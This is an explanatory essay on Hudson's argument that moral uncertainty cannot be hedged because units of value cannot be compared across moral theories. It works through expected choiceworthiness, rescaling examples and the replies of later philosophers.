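# Hudson's argument that moral uncertainty cannot be hedged

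## What is moral hedging, and why does it seem to need a common unit of value?

In *Subjectivization in Ethics* (1989), the philosopher James L. Hudson argued that a person who is unsure which moral theory is true cannot hedge between the theories, because nobody can compare a unit of value in one theory with a unit of value in another. Philosophers now call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. An intertheoretic comparison is a claim that a difference in value according to one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference in value according to another. The most common account of how to act under moral uncertainty depends on such claims.

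### Doubt about facts and doubt about morality

Most of the uncertainty people have to act under is about facts. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, imagines that the best science gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of an asteroid striking Earth in 20 years and wiping out humanity. A million-dollar device would push the asteroid off course, but only if work starts now. Obviously people should build the device, even though they will almost certainly have spent the money for nothing.

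Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are true, and it can remain even when one knows all the relevant facts. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know whether she is obliged to give up the meal, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

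Suppose someone thinks that eating meat is probably permissible but may be gravely wrong. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney holds that she seems to have at least some reason to avoid meat, and that this reason grows with her credence that eating it is wrong and with how wrong it would be. If she reasons this way, she is hedging, which means letting her choice depend on both how likely each moral theory is and how much is at stake according to it.

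Credence here means degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. The choiceworthiness of an option is how strong the reasons for it are according to a given moral theory. The simplest way to hedge is then to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC for short), which means choosing the option whose choiceworthiness, averaged over theories and weighted by credence, is highest. For an option A and theories T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₙ, the formula is

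EC(A) = p(T₁) × CW₁(A) + p(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + p(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where p(T₁) is the agent's credence in T₁ and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to T₁.

Suppose the meat-eater has credence 0.8 in a permissive theory and 0.2 in a strict one. For illustration, let the vegetable dish have a choiceworthiness of 0 on both theories. On the permissive theory, the meat dish is slightly better, at 1, because she would enjoy it more. On the strict theory, it is far worse, at −50. The expected choiceworthiness of the meat is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−50) = −9.2, and that of the vegetables is 0. So she should order the vegetables, even though she thinks the meat would probably have been fine.

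### Why hedging is attractive

If she ignored the stakes and followed the theory she found most probable, she would eat the meat, even if her credence in the strict theory were 0.49. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case like this, in which it seems reckless to go ahead with an act that would benefit a human very slightly and do massive harm to animals that have a 49% chance of moral standing.

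MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also argue, more generally, that factual and moral doubt are hard to keep apart in practice. In their example, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which attributes make something a person in the sense that matters. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules of choice, Sophie would have to determine which kind she had before deciding what to eat, and she might have reason to pay a good deal of money to find out. MacAskill and colleagues think this is bizarre, and it is hard to disagree.

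People can be in doubt about necessary truths, because credence is a state of the person. The 1,000th decimal digit of π could not have been different, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. So although an asteroid may or may not hit, while a basic moral truth could not have been otherwise, Sophie can have credences about both.

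None of this shows that hedging is always possible. MacAskill and colleagues themselves defend the plain form of MEC only for theories whose differences in choiceworthiness are comparable.

Some choices under moral uncertainty do not require a common unit of value. Suppose the diner would enjoy both dishes equally. Then the vegetables are as good as the meat on the permissive theory and better on the strict one, so she can choose them without knowing how value on one theory compares with value on the other. Decision theorists say that the vegetables dominate the meat, and *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* uses a similar restaurant example to make this point. But if she has even a small reason to prefer the meat, she has to weigh considerations on each side, and that requires a common unit.

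### What a theory's numbers mean

The formula adds numbers from different theories, but a moral theory may not contain any numbers. Suppose it ranks all the options, as well as gambles over them, such as a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C. If the ranking is consistent in certain ways, a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern shows how to turn it into numbers. We can give the worst option 0 and the best option 10. A third option then gets 8 if it is exactly as choiceworthy as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst.

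The result is an interval scale, which fixes the ratios of differences between options but leaves the zero point and the size of the unit free. Celsius and Fahrenheit are familiar examples. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20. In Fahrenheit, these steps are 68 to 104 (36 degrees) and 50 to 68 (18 degrees), so the first is still twice the second. Similarly, if the numbers CW(A), CW(B) and so on represent a theory correctly, then so do k × CW(A) + c, k × CW(B) + c and so on, for any constant c and any positive k.

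Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a tenth, or by a million, changes nothing in the theory. The order of the options, the ratio of any two gaps between them, and every judgement about gambles stay the same. For example, an option at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 is as good as an 80% chance of the best option, and so is an option at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some theories only rank options, or only sort them into permitted and forbidden, so they give the hedger no meaningful differences in value between options. Even when theories do provide such differences, the problem of finding a common unit remains.

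### One example, three verdicts

Take an agent with credence 0.6 in Theory 1 and 0.4 in Theory 2, who must choose between A, B and C.

| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 70 | 32.8 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 40 |

B's score, for instance, is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 70 = 4.8 + 28 = 32.8. C has the highest score, so MEC recommends C.

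But Theory 2's numbers could just as well have been 0, 7 and 10, or 0, 0.7 and 1. On each of these scales C is best, A is worst, and B lies seven tenths of the way up. Here are the expected scores when one rescales Theory 2 and leaves Theory 1 alone:

| Multiplier on Theory 2's numbers | A | B | C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 32.8 | 40 | C |
| 0.1 | 6 | 7.6 | 4 | B |
| 0.01 | 6 | 5.08 | 0.4 | A |

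The best option depends on the multiplier, even when the theories and the agent's credences stay the same. C is best for multipliers above 0.4, B for those between about 0.043 and 0.4, and A for anything smaller. MacAskill and colleagues use a similar table and warn that a reader who takes its numbers at face value has forgotten that each theory's scale can be stretched independently of the other's.

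The verdict therefore depends on the exchange rate, the number of units of value in one theory that equal one unit in the other. The first table implicitly uses a rate of one to one. The choice of zero points does not affect the ranking. Adding 1,000 to each of Theory 2's numbers raises the expected score of every option by 400 and leaves their order unchanged. The debate is therefore about a common unit, since the theories do not also need a common zero point.

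A change in the exchange rate between theories can affect the ranking of options as much as a large change in credence. Multiplying Theory 2's numbers by 0.1 has the same effect on the ranking as cutting the agent's credence in Theory 2 from 0.4 to about 0.06. With a multiplier of 0.01, the equivalent credence is below 0.007. If nothing settles the rate, an agent could have the right credences and still have no verdict.

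The meat-eater is in the same position. With a credence of 0.8 in the permissive theory and 0.2 in the strict one, the two dishes have equal expected value when the wrong of eating meat, on the strict theory, is four times as large as the extra enjoyment is on the permissive theory. She should order the vegetables if the ratio is higher than four and the meat if it is lower. The figure of 50 gave a clear answer, but it did not come from either theory.

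Tarsney has a starker case, in which the agent must decide whether to kill one person to save several others. She splits her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism, which favours the killing, and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. Suppose someone tells her that she ought to kill if she would save seven people or more, but not if she would save six. Since one person dies in the process, this amounts to saying that the wrong of the killing, on the second theory, is worth somewhere between five and six lives on the first. Why not three lives, or eleven? Tarsney finds it hard to imagine what could make any such figure correct, or how anyone could discover it. (He does think that better answers are available for theories that resemble each other more closely.)

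### Why uncertainty about facts raises no such problem

Decision theorists also use a weighted average for factual uncertainty, and there the free choice of unit causes no problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Frank Jackson's case of a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a perfect cure scores 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so Jill should prescribe A.

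If we multiply every number by 0.1, A has 9 while B and C still have 0. Multiplying by any positive number keeps the order the same, because all the scores come from a single moral outlook and a change of unit multiplies them all by the same factor.

The problem returns only if Jill rescales the values for one possibility and not the other. Suppose she multiplies by 0.01 only the values that apply if B is the fatal drug. Drug A then scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 45.45, and drug B scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1) = 49.5. Drug B now has the higher expected value, even though it has an even chance of killing her patient. This is a mistake because she has treated the patient's death as a hundred times less bad in one case than in the other, which is inconsistent with her moral outlook. But when the two columns belong to two moral theories, rescaling just one of them contradicts neither theory.

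The same goes for the asteroid. As Sepielli points out, every moral outlook that a decision-maker is likely to find plausible treats the loss of humanity as far worse than the loss of a million dollars, so she has a rough common scale for the outcomes. Even very different outcomes can be compared within a theory. For example, a theory that values both pleasure and beauty can include a rate for trading one against the other, and an agent who is certain of that theory can use the rate when she is unsure of the facts. But an agent who is unsure which of two theories is true needs a rate for converting value in one theory into value in the other, and the rates within each theory don't provide it.

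## What did Hudson argue, and how did later sceptics restate it?

Hudson's paper appeared in the *American Philosophical Quarterly* in July 1989 (volume 26, pages 221–229). It is about how far a moral theory should be adapted to the ignorance of the person who has to act on it, and exchange rates between theories are only part of that subject. "Subjectivization", a term in the paper's title, is Hudson's word for making what an agent ought to do depend on the agent's own beliefs.

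### Fitting ethics to what the agent does not know

Hudson begins by distinguishing objective theories from subjective ones, in a passage that Holly M. Smith quotes in *Subjective Rightness* (2010). An objective theory gives conditions for right action that an agent may often be unable to use, whereas the conditions in a subjective theory "guarantee the agent's ability to use them to guide her actions".

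One of Smith's cases shows why anyone would want the second kind of theory. A plane has hit a skyscraper, and Pete, a security guard, must direct the office workers to the lifts or the stairs. He thinks they have a 20% chance of surviving if they take the lifts, which may fail before reaching the ground, and a 50% chance if they take the stairs, where they may not get out in time. His moral code requires him to save the workers' lives but doesn't cover what to do when he can't be sure of saving them. There is a clear sense in which he should choose the stairs, even if the lifts would in fact have kept running and everyone on the stairs dies.

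Many utilitarians have subjectivized their theory by replacing actual consequences with expected ones, so that the right act is the one with the best expected results given what the agent believes.

Smith counts Hudson among the many philosophers who think that a main function of moral theories, or even the main one, is to guide decisions. On that view, a theory that gives Pete no answer is defective, and adapting it to his ignorance of the facts fixes it.

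A person who is unsure which moral theory is true needs guidance, just as a person who is unsure of the facts does. In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Sepielli says he had always found it obvious that some norms must take account of moral uncertainty, since no others could guide a morally uncertain agent. He admits that this threatens a regress, because the agent may also be unsure which norm for handling uncertainty is correct. He lists Hudson among the writers who reject the usual proposal, maximizing expected value across theories. They consider it undesirable or even impossible because, they argue, comparisons of value between theories are meaningless.

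### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Moral theories are supposed to guide choices, so ethics has reason to fit itself to what the agent does not know.
2. One thing she may not know is which moral theory is true. To treat this ignorance as it treats ignorance of fact, ethics would have to let her hedge between theories.
3. Hedging needs a common unit of value. (First main premise.)
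4. Different moral theories have no common unit. (Second main premise.)
5. So she cannot hedge, and ethics cannot fit itself to moral ignorance in the way it fits itself to ignorance of fact.

If the argument works, the agent still has her credence in each theory and each theory's ranking of her options, but she has no way to weigh a loss on one ranking against a gain on another.

Some defenders of hedging accept much of the premise that hedging needs a common unit. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, an opponent of hedging, considers an argument that starts from two claims, that eating a steak might be wrong and that eating vegetables is certainly permissible. He denies that adding any further premise would yield a sound argument that one should not eat the steak. Sepielli agrees with him here, although he rejects Weatherson's general position. Words like "wrong" and "permissible" only sort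 actions into two categories. Sepielli thinks that to reach a verdict, we also need to know how wrong eating the steak might be and how strong the reasons for eating it are. Once we include degrees of wrongness from different moral views in the calculation, we have to ask whether they are on the same scale.

Still, an agent can respond to moral doubt without weighing stakes. Catholic theologians debated rules for doing so centuries before Hudson. Rigorism, as *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* describes it, is roughly the view that an agent sins if she does something that has any chance of being wrong. Laxism is the view that she does not sin if the act has any chance of not being wrong. Neither rule needs an exchange rate, but both are crude. Rigorism doesn't help an agent who thinks that each of her options might be wrong, and laxism allows her to do something that is very probably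 monstrous. Hudson's argument is aimed at hedging, which takes account of stakes as well as probabilities, so it doesn't show that moral doubt must be irrelevant to choice.

The premise that different theories have no common unit can also apply to all pairs of theories or only to some. If it applies to all pairs, nobody can ever hedge. If it applies only to some, then some people sometimes can't hedge, which is a far less damaging conclusion.

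### How central was incomparability to Hudson?

MacAskill and colleagues place Hudson among the sceptics who hold that differences in choiceworthiness are always incomparable across theories. They contrast this group with John Broome, who thinks such differences are almost always incomparable.

In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney gives a slightly different account. He names Hudson as an early source of the problem, and as a critic who doubted that anything could explain why a particular number of units of value on one theory equals a given wrong on another. But he lists Gracely, Gustafsson and Torpman, Nissan-Rozen, and Hedden, not Hudson, as the opponents of hedging who particularly stress the problem.

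The two accounts are compatible. Hudson's case against hedging depends on incomparability, but he raises it in a paper about which kinds of ignorance ethics should accommodate. Later writers treated incomparability as a topic of its own. In 1989 there was hardly any debate on the subject. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, describes the philosophical literature before Lockhart's 2000 book as "a very few papers" and names six, the earliest from 1977.

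Other philosophers treat factual and moral ignorance differently for reasons unrelated to units. Weatherson agrees that Carla does wrong if she bakes a cake with a powder that is probably sweetener but may be arsenic. He thinks Martha, who eats a steak believing that this is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong, does wrong only if eating it really is wrong. He argues that if Martha gives up the steak without valuing the cow's interests, she must be acting out of concern for morality as such, which he thinks is a bad motive. Sepielli replies that someone with a credence of 0.5 that animal suffering matters can be moved, to some degree, by the suffering itself.

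Hudson's case against hedging would fail if someone discovered a perfect exchange rate between moral theories, but Weatherson's objection would remain. Tarsney divides the opponents of hedging along these lines. Weatherson, Harman and Hedden hold that an agent's moral beliefs make no difference to what she ought to do. Nissan-Rozen, Gustafsson and Torpman take the more moderate position that an agent should not weigh the reasons of rival theories against each other.

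### No scale of wrongness outside the theories

Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, gave a rationale for Hudson's premise. He asked whether an agent should go ahead with an action or play safe when the ethical system most likely to be valid modestly supports the action and a less plausible one strongly condemns it. He argued that comparing degrees of support and opposition between ethical frameworks is invalid because the frameworks generally involve fundamentally different ways of seeing the ethical world.

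A utilitarian may think a comforting lie slightly better than the truth, while a Kantian thinks it seriously wrong. The Kantian is comparing the lie with other things that Kantians condemn, and the utilitarian is comparing it with other gains and losses of happiness. To say that the serious wrong outweighs the slight benefit, we would need a scale of wrongness that belongs to neither theory, and Gracely holds that no such scale exists.

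Gracely concluded that one should act on the most defensible system, a position close to what philosophers now call My Favourite Theory. This does not follow from incomparability alone, because the lack of a common scale is a reason not to weigh the verdicts against each other but does not justify choosing between them by probability.

Gracely's rationale is also weaker for closely related theories, because two utilitarians who disagree about a single point do not see the ethical world in fundamentally different ways. If even theories like theirs cannot be compared, the sceptic has a much better case.

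### When one theory swamps the other

Brian Hedden argued this point in 2016 using two versions of utilitarianism. On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, while on the average view it has the highest wellbeing per person. In Hedden's example, as quoted by MacAskill and colleagues, an agent can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. If one unit of total wellbeing counts the same as one unit of average wellbeing, she should choose the larger population unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view, a conclusion Hedden calls crazy.

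The figure follows if each person starts with 1 unit of happiness. The total rises from 6 billion units to 12 billion (24 billion × 0.5), a gain of 6 billion, while the average falls by 0.5. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view, so a credence in the total view of about 1 in 12 billion is enough to decide the matter.

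One might reply that Hedden's exchange rate is silly. In a fixed population of 6 billion, raising the average by 1 unit raises the total by 6 billion units, so it seems more natural to count 1 unit of average wellbeing as 6 billion units of total wellbeing. For each rate, the table shows the credence in the total view above which the agent should choose growth when average happiness halves.

| New population | Gain in total wellbeing | Credence needed at 1 to 1 | Credence needed at 6 billion to 1 |
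|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 billion | 50 million | 1 in 100 million | 98.4% |
| 24 billion | 6 billion | 1 in 12 billion | 33.3% |
| 600 billion | 294 billion | 1 in 588 billion | 1.0% |

At the new rate, Hedden's original case looks ordinary, and the agent should choose growth if her credence in the total view is above one third. But it is unclear why the rate should be based on the population before the change. If she bases it on the 24 billion people who would exist afterwards, the threshold is two thirds. The two theories can be matched at any one population size, but each size gives a different rate.

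Hedden considered various ways of giving the theories a common unit and concluded that the problem could not be solved. Whatever the exchange rate between the theories' units, if the fall in average happiness is fixed, the average view swamps the total view for smaller increases in population and the reverse happens for larger ones, as the last column shows.

The pattern may not be a fault. Hedging is supposed to respond to stakes, and a gain of 294 billion units matters far more on the total view than a gain of 50 million. People may still find it troubling that the loss on the average view stays at 0.5 however many people are added, while the gain on the total view has no limit. At any fixed rate, a large enough population will outweigh almost any doubt about the total view. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who studied such cases at length in 2017, are inclined to accept this result as a true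 consequence of hedging.

Someone who can't accept it still has a choice about what to blame. Swamping occurs only when the agent has put both theories on one scale, so the fault may lie in maximizing an expected value and not in the comparison. MacAskill and colleagues mention this response, and they also point out how little a single case can establish. At most, it shows that these two theories don't compare. Other pairs seem to compare easily, such as two forms of utilitarianism that agree about humans and differ only on whether animals count. (The swamping case itself came from the defenders' side: Ord devised it, and MacAskill used it in his thesis in 2014.)

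Tarsney concludes that if hedging works for some moral doubts and fails for others, we should distinguish doubts that allow comparison from doubts that don't. Hudson would then be wrong to draw the line between factual and moral ignorance.

### The arbitrary unit

A sceptic who wants to rule out every comparison needs an argument that does not depend on particular cases. MacAskill and colleagues find one in Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) and call it the arbitrary unit argument.

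The argument starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that a consistent ranking of gambles gives a theory an interval scale, whose unit is arbitrary. If there is nothing more to choiceworthiness than this ranking, then nothing could make a unit on one theory larger than, smaller than or equal to a unit on another, so comparing them is meaningless.

The argument would apply even to theories that agree on nearly everything. Suppose two theories both hold that saving more lives is always better. On the neutral theory, value rises in proportion to the number of lives saved. On the cautious theory, it rises with the square root of that number, which makes the theory averse to risk. An agent with equal credence in both can either save 36 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 100 people or nobody. In expected value, the neutral theory favours the gamble by 50 to 36, and the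 cautious theory favours the certain rescue by 6 to 5.

She could set the scales so that saving one person rather than none counts equally on both. The gamble then wins, because its lead of 14 on the neutral theory outweighs the certain rescue's lead of 1 on the cautious one. Or she could match the scales at the hundredth life, which is worth 1 unit on the neutral theory and about 0.05 on the cautious one. The certain rescue's lead of 1 then equals about 20 neutral units, so it wins. Neither way of matching the scales changes either theory's ranking.

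Nissan-Rozen also offers a counterexample to hedging, involving agents who face both moral and factual uncertainty. It relies on a principle he calls Standard Dominance. MacAskill and colleagues reply that anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously, and is unsure how risk-averse morality requires her to be, should not find that principle plausible. They say the counterexample fails without it. The arbitrary unit argument does not rely on Standard Dominance.

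MacAskill and colleagues reply that if the arbitrary unit argument were sound, no two theories could ever be compared, yet two utilitarians who disagree only about animals seem to agree on how much a human life matters. They recognise that this raises a puzzle more than it refutes the argument. The obvious assumption to question is that a theory's account of value consists only of its ranking of gambles.

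### The analogy with comparing people

The same difficulty arises for people's preferences, which were von Neumann and Morgenstern's subject. Each person's choices among gambles fix a scale for that person's preferences, but they don't determine how its units compare with those of another person's scale. From choices alone, we couldn't say that a man with a broken leg wants a painkiller more than a woman with a mild headache does. Most people think we can say this, although economists have long argued about such comparisons.

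MacAskill and colleagues try to derive comparisons between moral views from comparisons between preferences. In their example, Laura used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong, and now she thinks it is outrageous. If she is morally conscientious, her preference against stealing has grown in proportion to how wrong she believes it to be. So if we can compare the strength of her preferences then and now, we can also compare how wrong stealing is on her old and new views. They acknowledge that economists dispute whether the strength of preferences can be compared, and simply assume the common-sense view that it can.

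A sceptic can reply that our talk about Laura may mean only that stealing has moved down her list. MacAskill and colleagues consider a version of this reply for two people. James places extramarital sex at about the 40th percentile of choiceworthiness, between jaywalking and lying, and Jane places it at about the 20th, between lying and murder. These are positions within each person's own ranking, so they require no common unit.

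MacAskill and colleagues answer that hedging would then make no sense, yet it seems plausible that Sophie, the diner unsure about chickens, should avoid the chicken even if eating it is probably slightly better. They argue that the best explanation of why this seems plausible is that we can compare the stakes. This argument has some force, but Hudson would have little reason to accept it, since he disputes that such hedging makes sense.

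The analogy is also imperfect. When we judge that one person's pain is worse than another's, we can consider not only their choices but also their injuries, their faces and what we know of human bodies. A moral theory offers no such evidence, so if anything beyond its ranking of gambles fixes the size of its unit, it must be something in the theory's content, such as its account of what is valuable and why.

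## Can units of value be compared across moral theories?

A hedger may be able to line up two theories' scales by using something the theories have in common. In 2009, Sepielli proposed using a ranking of options that appears in both. His example is a person who isn't sure whether to buy factory-farmed meat but is certain how three other acts compare. Harmlessly driving up the wages of unskilled workers (A) is slightly better than buying an alternative to the meat (B), which is far better than paying for cruelty to human beings (C).

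She is unsure whether buying the meat is morally equivalent to A or to C. On a permissive view, it is equivalent to A because it slightly raises farm workers' wages. On a strict view, it is equivalent to C because mistreating animals is as bad as mistreating people.

Suppose the gap between B and C is 50 times the gap between A and B on both views. Sepielli proposed treating the smaller gap as equally large on both views, which makes it a common unit. Buying the meat is then 1 unit better than buying the alternative on the permissive view and 50 units worse on the strict one. She should avoid the meat if her credence in the strict view is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

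### Why a shared ranking is not enough

Sepielli credits Toby Ord and Brian Hedden with showing that this doesn't work. Two theories can agree on the ratio between two gaps without agreeing on the size of either, and they may share more than one ratio. Here is an example with five options.

| Gap in value | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 10 |
| B to C | 1 | 10 |
| C to D | 10 | 2 |
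| D to E | 5 | 1 |

The gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C on both theories, so under Sepielli's rule, we match these gaps across the theories. One unit of Theory 1 is then worth 10 units of Theory 2. But the gap from C to D is twice the gap from D to E on both theories, so we must match those gaps too, which makes one unit of Theory 1 worth only 0.2 units of Theory 2. The two rates differ by a factor of 50, which is easily enough to reverse a verdict.

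Familiar theories produce the same contradiction. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Annie and Betty are 16, and each will live nine more years if someone saves her. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first, so the rule treats the value of saving one girl as equal across the two theories. That value is 9 units for the utilitarian. If the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length, it is √25 − √16 = 1 unit for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units.

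If Annie and Betty are 64, the utilitarian value is still 9, but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian unit now equals about 17 utilitarian units. MacAskill and colleagues get 18 because they round 0.54 to 0.5. Sepielli has given up the proposal.

### Shared values and particular versions of theories

Jacob Ross had suggested in 2006 that we look at the values that explain the rankings. The permissive and strict views of meat agree about A, B and C because both recognise, for example, the value of human pleasure and the badness of human pain. Sepielli thinks this improves on his own proposal but has a similar gap. Two theories might agree on the ratios and on which values explain them, but still differ on how much those values matter.

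He now thinks the description of the theories was incomplete. He imagines a university student who learns about factory farming and begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to human beings. She thinks factory farming might be terrible, not that cruelty to human beings might be only as bad as she used to think factory farming was. So on the strict view she has in mind, cruelty to humans is exactly as bad as it is on her old view. Another version of the strict view, with all the differences in value between options shrunk to a fiftieth, would rank every option the same way, but she has no credence in it.

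Sepielli holds that a comparison between two theories can be part of their content. He suggests we overlook this because someone choosing a single theory to live by needs only its ranking and perhaps the reasons behind it. This seems right about the student, but it doesn't help someone who starts with two finished theories.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, describes one person of each kind. Inti is unsure whether to eat a fish because her own intuitions conflict. If animal suffering is negligible, she assigns eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1, since avoiding it would frustrate her. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, avoiding the fish is still −1, because her frustration is just as bad, but eating it is −6. With a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding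 it −1, so she should not eat it. Because she built both hypotheses with the same unit of value, she doesn't have to convert between them.

Extani has the same question about fish, but he is unsure whether to follow the moral theory of W. D. Ross, an early twentieth-century defender of a plurality of duties, or that of the utilitarian Peter Singer. Even if he found a numerical value function in each man's writings, he would have no reason to think that the two functions used the same unit. Aboodi concludes that the origin of a person's doubt matters more than whether she thinks of it as doubt about theories. The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that agents could avoid the problem by spreading their credence over the possible values of their options instead of over theories. Aboodi replies that Extani would still need a common unit for those values.

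### Clara and the value of beauty

Tarsney develops a case in which the common unit is easy to see. Clara is certain that she should produce as much value as possible, and certain that pleasure is valuable. She doesn't know whether beauty is valuable too. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and let an aestheton be the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty counts. If p is her credence that only pleasure counts, then the expected value of an option O is

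EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

The hedons count in full because they have value on both theories, while the aesthetons count only in proportion to Clara's credence that beauty matters. Suppose p is 0.7 and she can create either a garden that yields 10 hedons and 20 aesthetons or a swimming pool that yields 14 hedons and no beauty. The garden scores 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16, which beats the pool's 14, even though she thinks pleasure is probably all that matters.

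The formula assumes a hedon has the same value on both theories, and Tarsney admits this assumption can fail. Clara might accept the pleasure-only theory only if there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, and the broader theory only if morality is the pursuit of whatever we happen to value. She then has no obvious reason to think a hedon matters equally on both. If it mattered a tenth as much on the broader theory, the garden would score 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 30 = 7.9 and the pool 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 14 = 10.22, so she should build the pool.

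Hudson had considered a case much like Clara's and drawn the opposite conclusion. In a passage Tarsney quotes, Hudson describes an agent who has credence 0.6 that only pleasure is good and 0.4 that only self-realization is. One act produces ten hedons and two "reals" (units of self-realization), and another produces nine hedons and thirty reals. Hudson asks whether the difference of 28 reals is greater than the difference of one hedon. He answers that the agent herself believes there is no common measure, because she is sure that either pleasure or self-realization is worthless.

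By the usual formula, the second act is better if one hedon is worth less than about 18.7 reals (0.4 × 28 ÷ 0.6). Hudson is right that nothing in the agent's beliefs settles whether it is. But the agent is unusual in having ruled out the possibility that pleasure and self-realization are both good. Suppose she instead has a credence of 0.1 that both are good and that one real is then worth half a hedon, which leaves, say, 0.55 for pleasure alone and 0.35 for self-realization alone. Tarsney allows such a mixed theory to link the other two, so its exchange rate applies to them as well. Hedons then have a weight of 0.65 and reals 0.45. Measured in hedons, the first act scores 0.65 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 = 6.95, and the second scores 0.65 × 9 + 0.45 × 15 = 12.6.

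She has a view about how pleasure and self-realization would compare if both mattered, and it is natural to keep that view when she wonders whether one of them matters at all. This is how a theory she mostly disbelieves can fix the rate between two others, though that may seem strange. The approach fails for someone like Beth, an agent in MacAskill and colleagues' book, who is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable if both were valuable. Hudson's conclusion seems right for her.

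Links between theories can also conflict. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent who divides her credence equally among three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If every unit kept its value from theory to theory, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that the agent should hold the value of pleasure constant unless she has some belief that explains why it changes, and that an agent with these three theories and no such belief is irrational.

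MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the question, since the sceptic denies that she needs any belief about how pleasure compares across theories. They want to know what makes a comparison true, but Tarsney explains only what Clara may reasonably believe. Still, his account is a fairly strong reply to Hudson because it gives Clara a reasonable way to allow for her uncertainty, which Hudson claimed was impossible for an agent in this kind of doubt.

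### How far shared content reaches

Tarsney calls a group of theories a comparability class if their shared content allows comparisons among them. He thinks an agent can hedge within such a class, even if she needs some other rule for choosing between classes. He leaves open how large the classes are.

Tarsney's example of Simone is harder than Clara's. She is unsure whether everyone's wellbeing counts equally or whether the interests of people below some threshold count double. The second theory could either raise the weight of the badly off or lower the weight of everyone else, and Tarsney uses the theory's explanation to decide which. If deprivation is bad in itself, beyond the suffering it causes, the theory raises the weight of the badly off. If people who already have enough can't reasonably demand as much of others, it lowers the weight of the better off.

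The theory might offer no explanation. Tarsney thinks Simone could still say that the interests of the badly off count between one and two times as much as on the equal view. Suppose she has equal credence in both theories and can give 10 units of wellbeing to someone above the threshold or 8 to someone below it. The equal view favours the better-off person by 2. The other theory favours the badly-off person by 8 − 5 = 3 at the bottom of the range and by 16 − 10 = 6 at the top, so she should help the badly-off person. If she could give that person only 7 units, the equal view would favour the better-off person by 3 and the other theory would favour the badly-off person by between 2 and 4, so what she should do would depend on the exact rate.

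Some classes of theories need no unit of value. David, another of Tarsney's agents, is certain that an absolute prohibition rules out any act that he thinks would more likely than not violate it. He can kill Thomas to save ten people, but Thomas may be an innocent threat, and killing innocent threats may be forbidden. If David treats these possibilities as independent, with credences of 0.6 and 0.7, his credence that the killing is forbidden is 0.42. That is below 0.5, so he may go ahead. He can apply his rule for factual doubt to moral doubt too, but only because every theory he believes in contains that rule.

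### Theories that differ only in how much matters

MacAskill and colleagues use three kinds of case to argue against general scepticism about such comparisons. In the first, two views differ on a single issue. For example, we say that our obligation to give to charity is much stronger if Singer is right about the poor than if he is wrong. In the second, two complete theories differ only about whose interests count, as with the two utilitarians who disagree about animals. In the third, we compare people's outlooks, such as Laura's old and new views of theft.

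Another of their examples is a problem for the sceptic's attempt to reduce such judgements to positions in a ranking. Ursula used to think that wrongful acts were ten times as wrong as wrongful omissions, and now thinks they are equally wrong. She may have concluded that omissions are worse than she thought or that acts are less bad, and her new ranking is the same either way. But in the first case it may be fitting for her to feel horror at the deaths she failed to prevent, and in the second to blame killers less.

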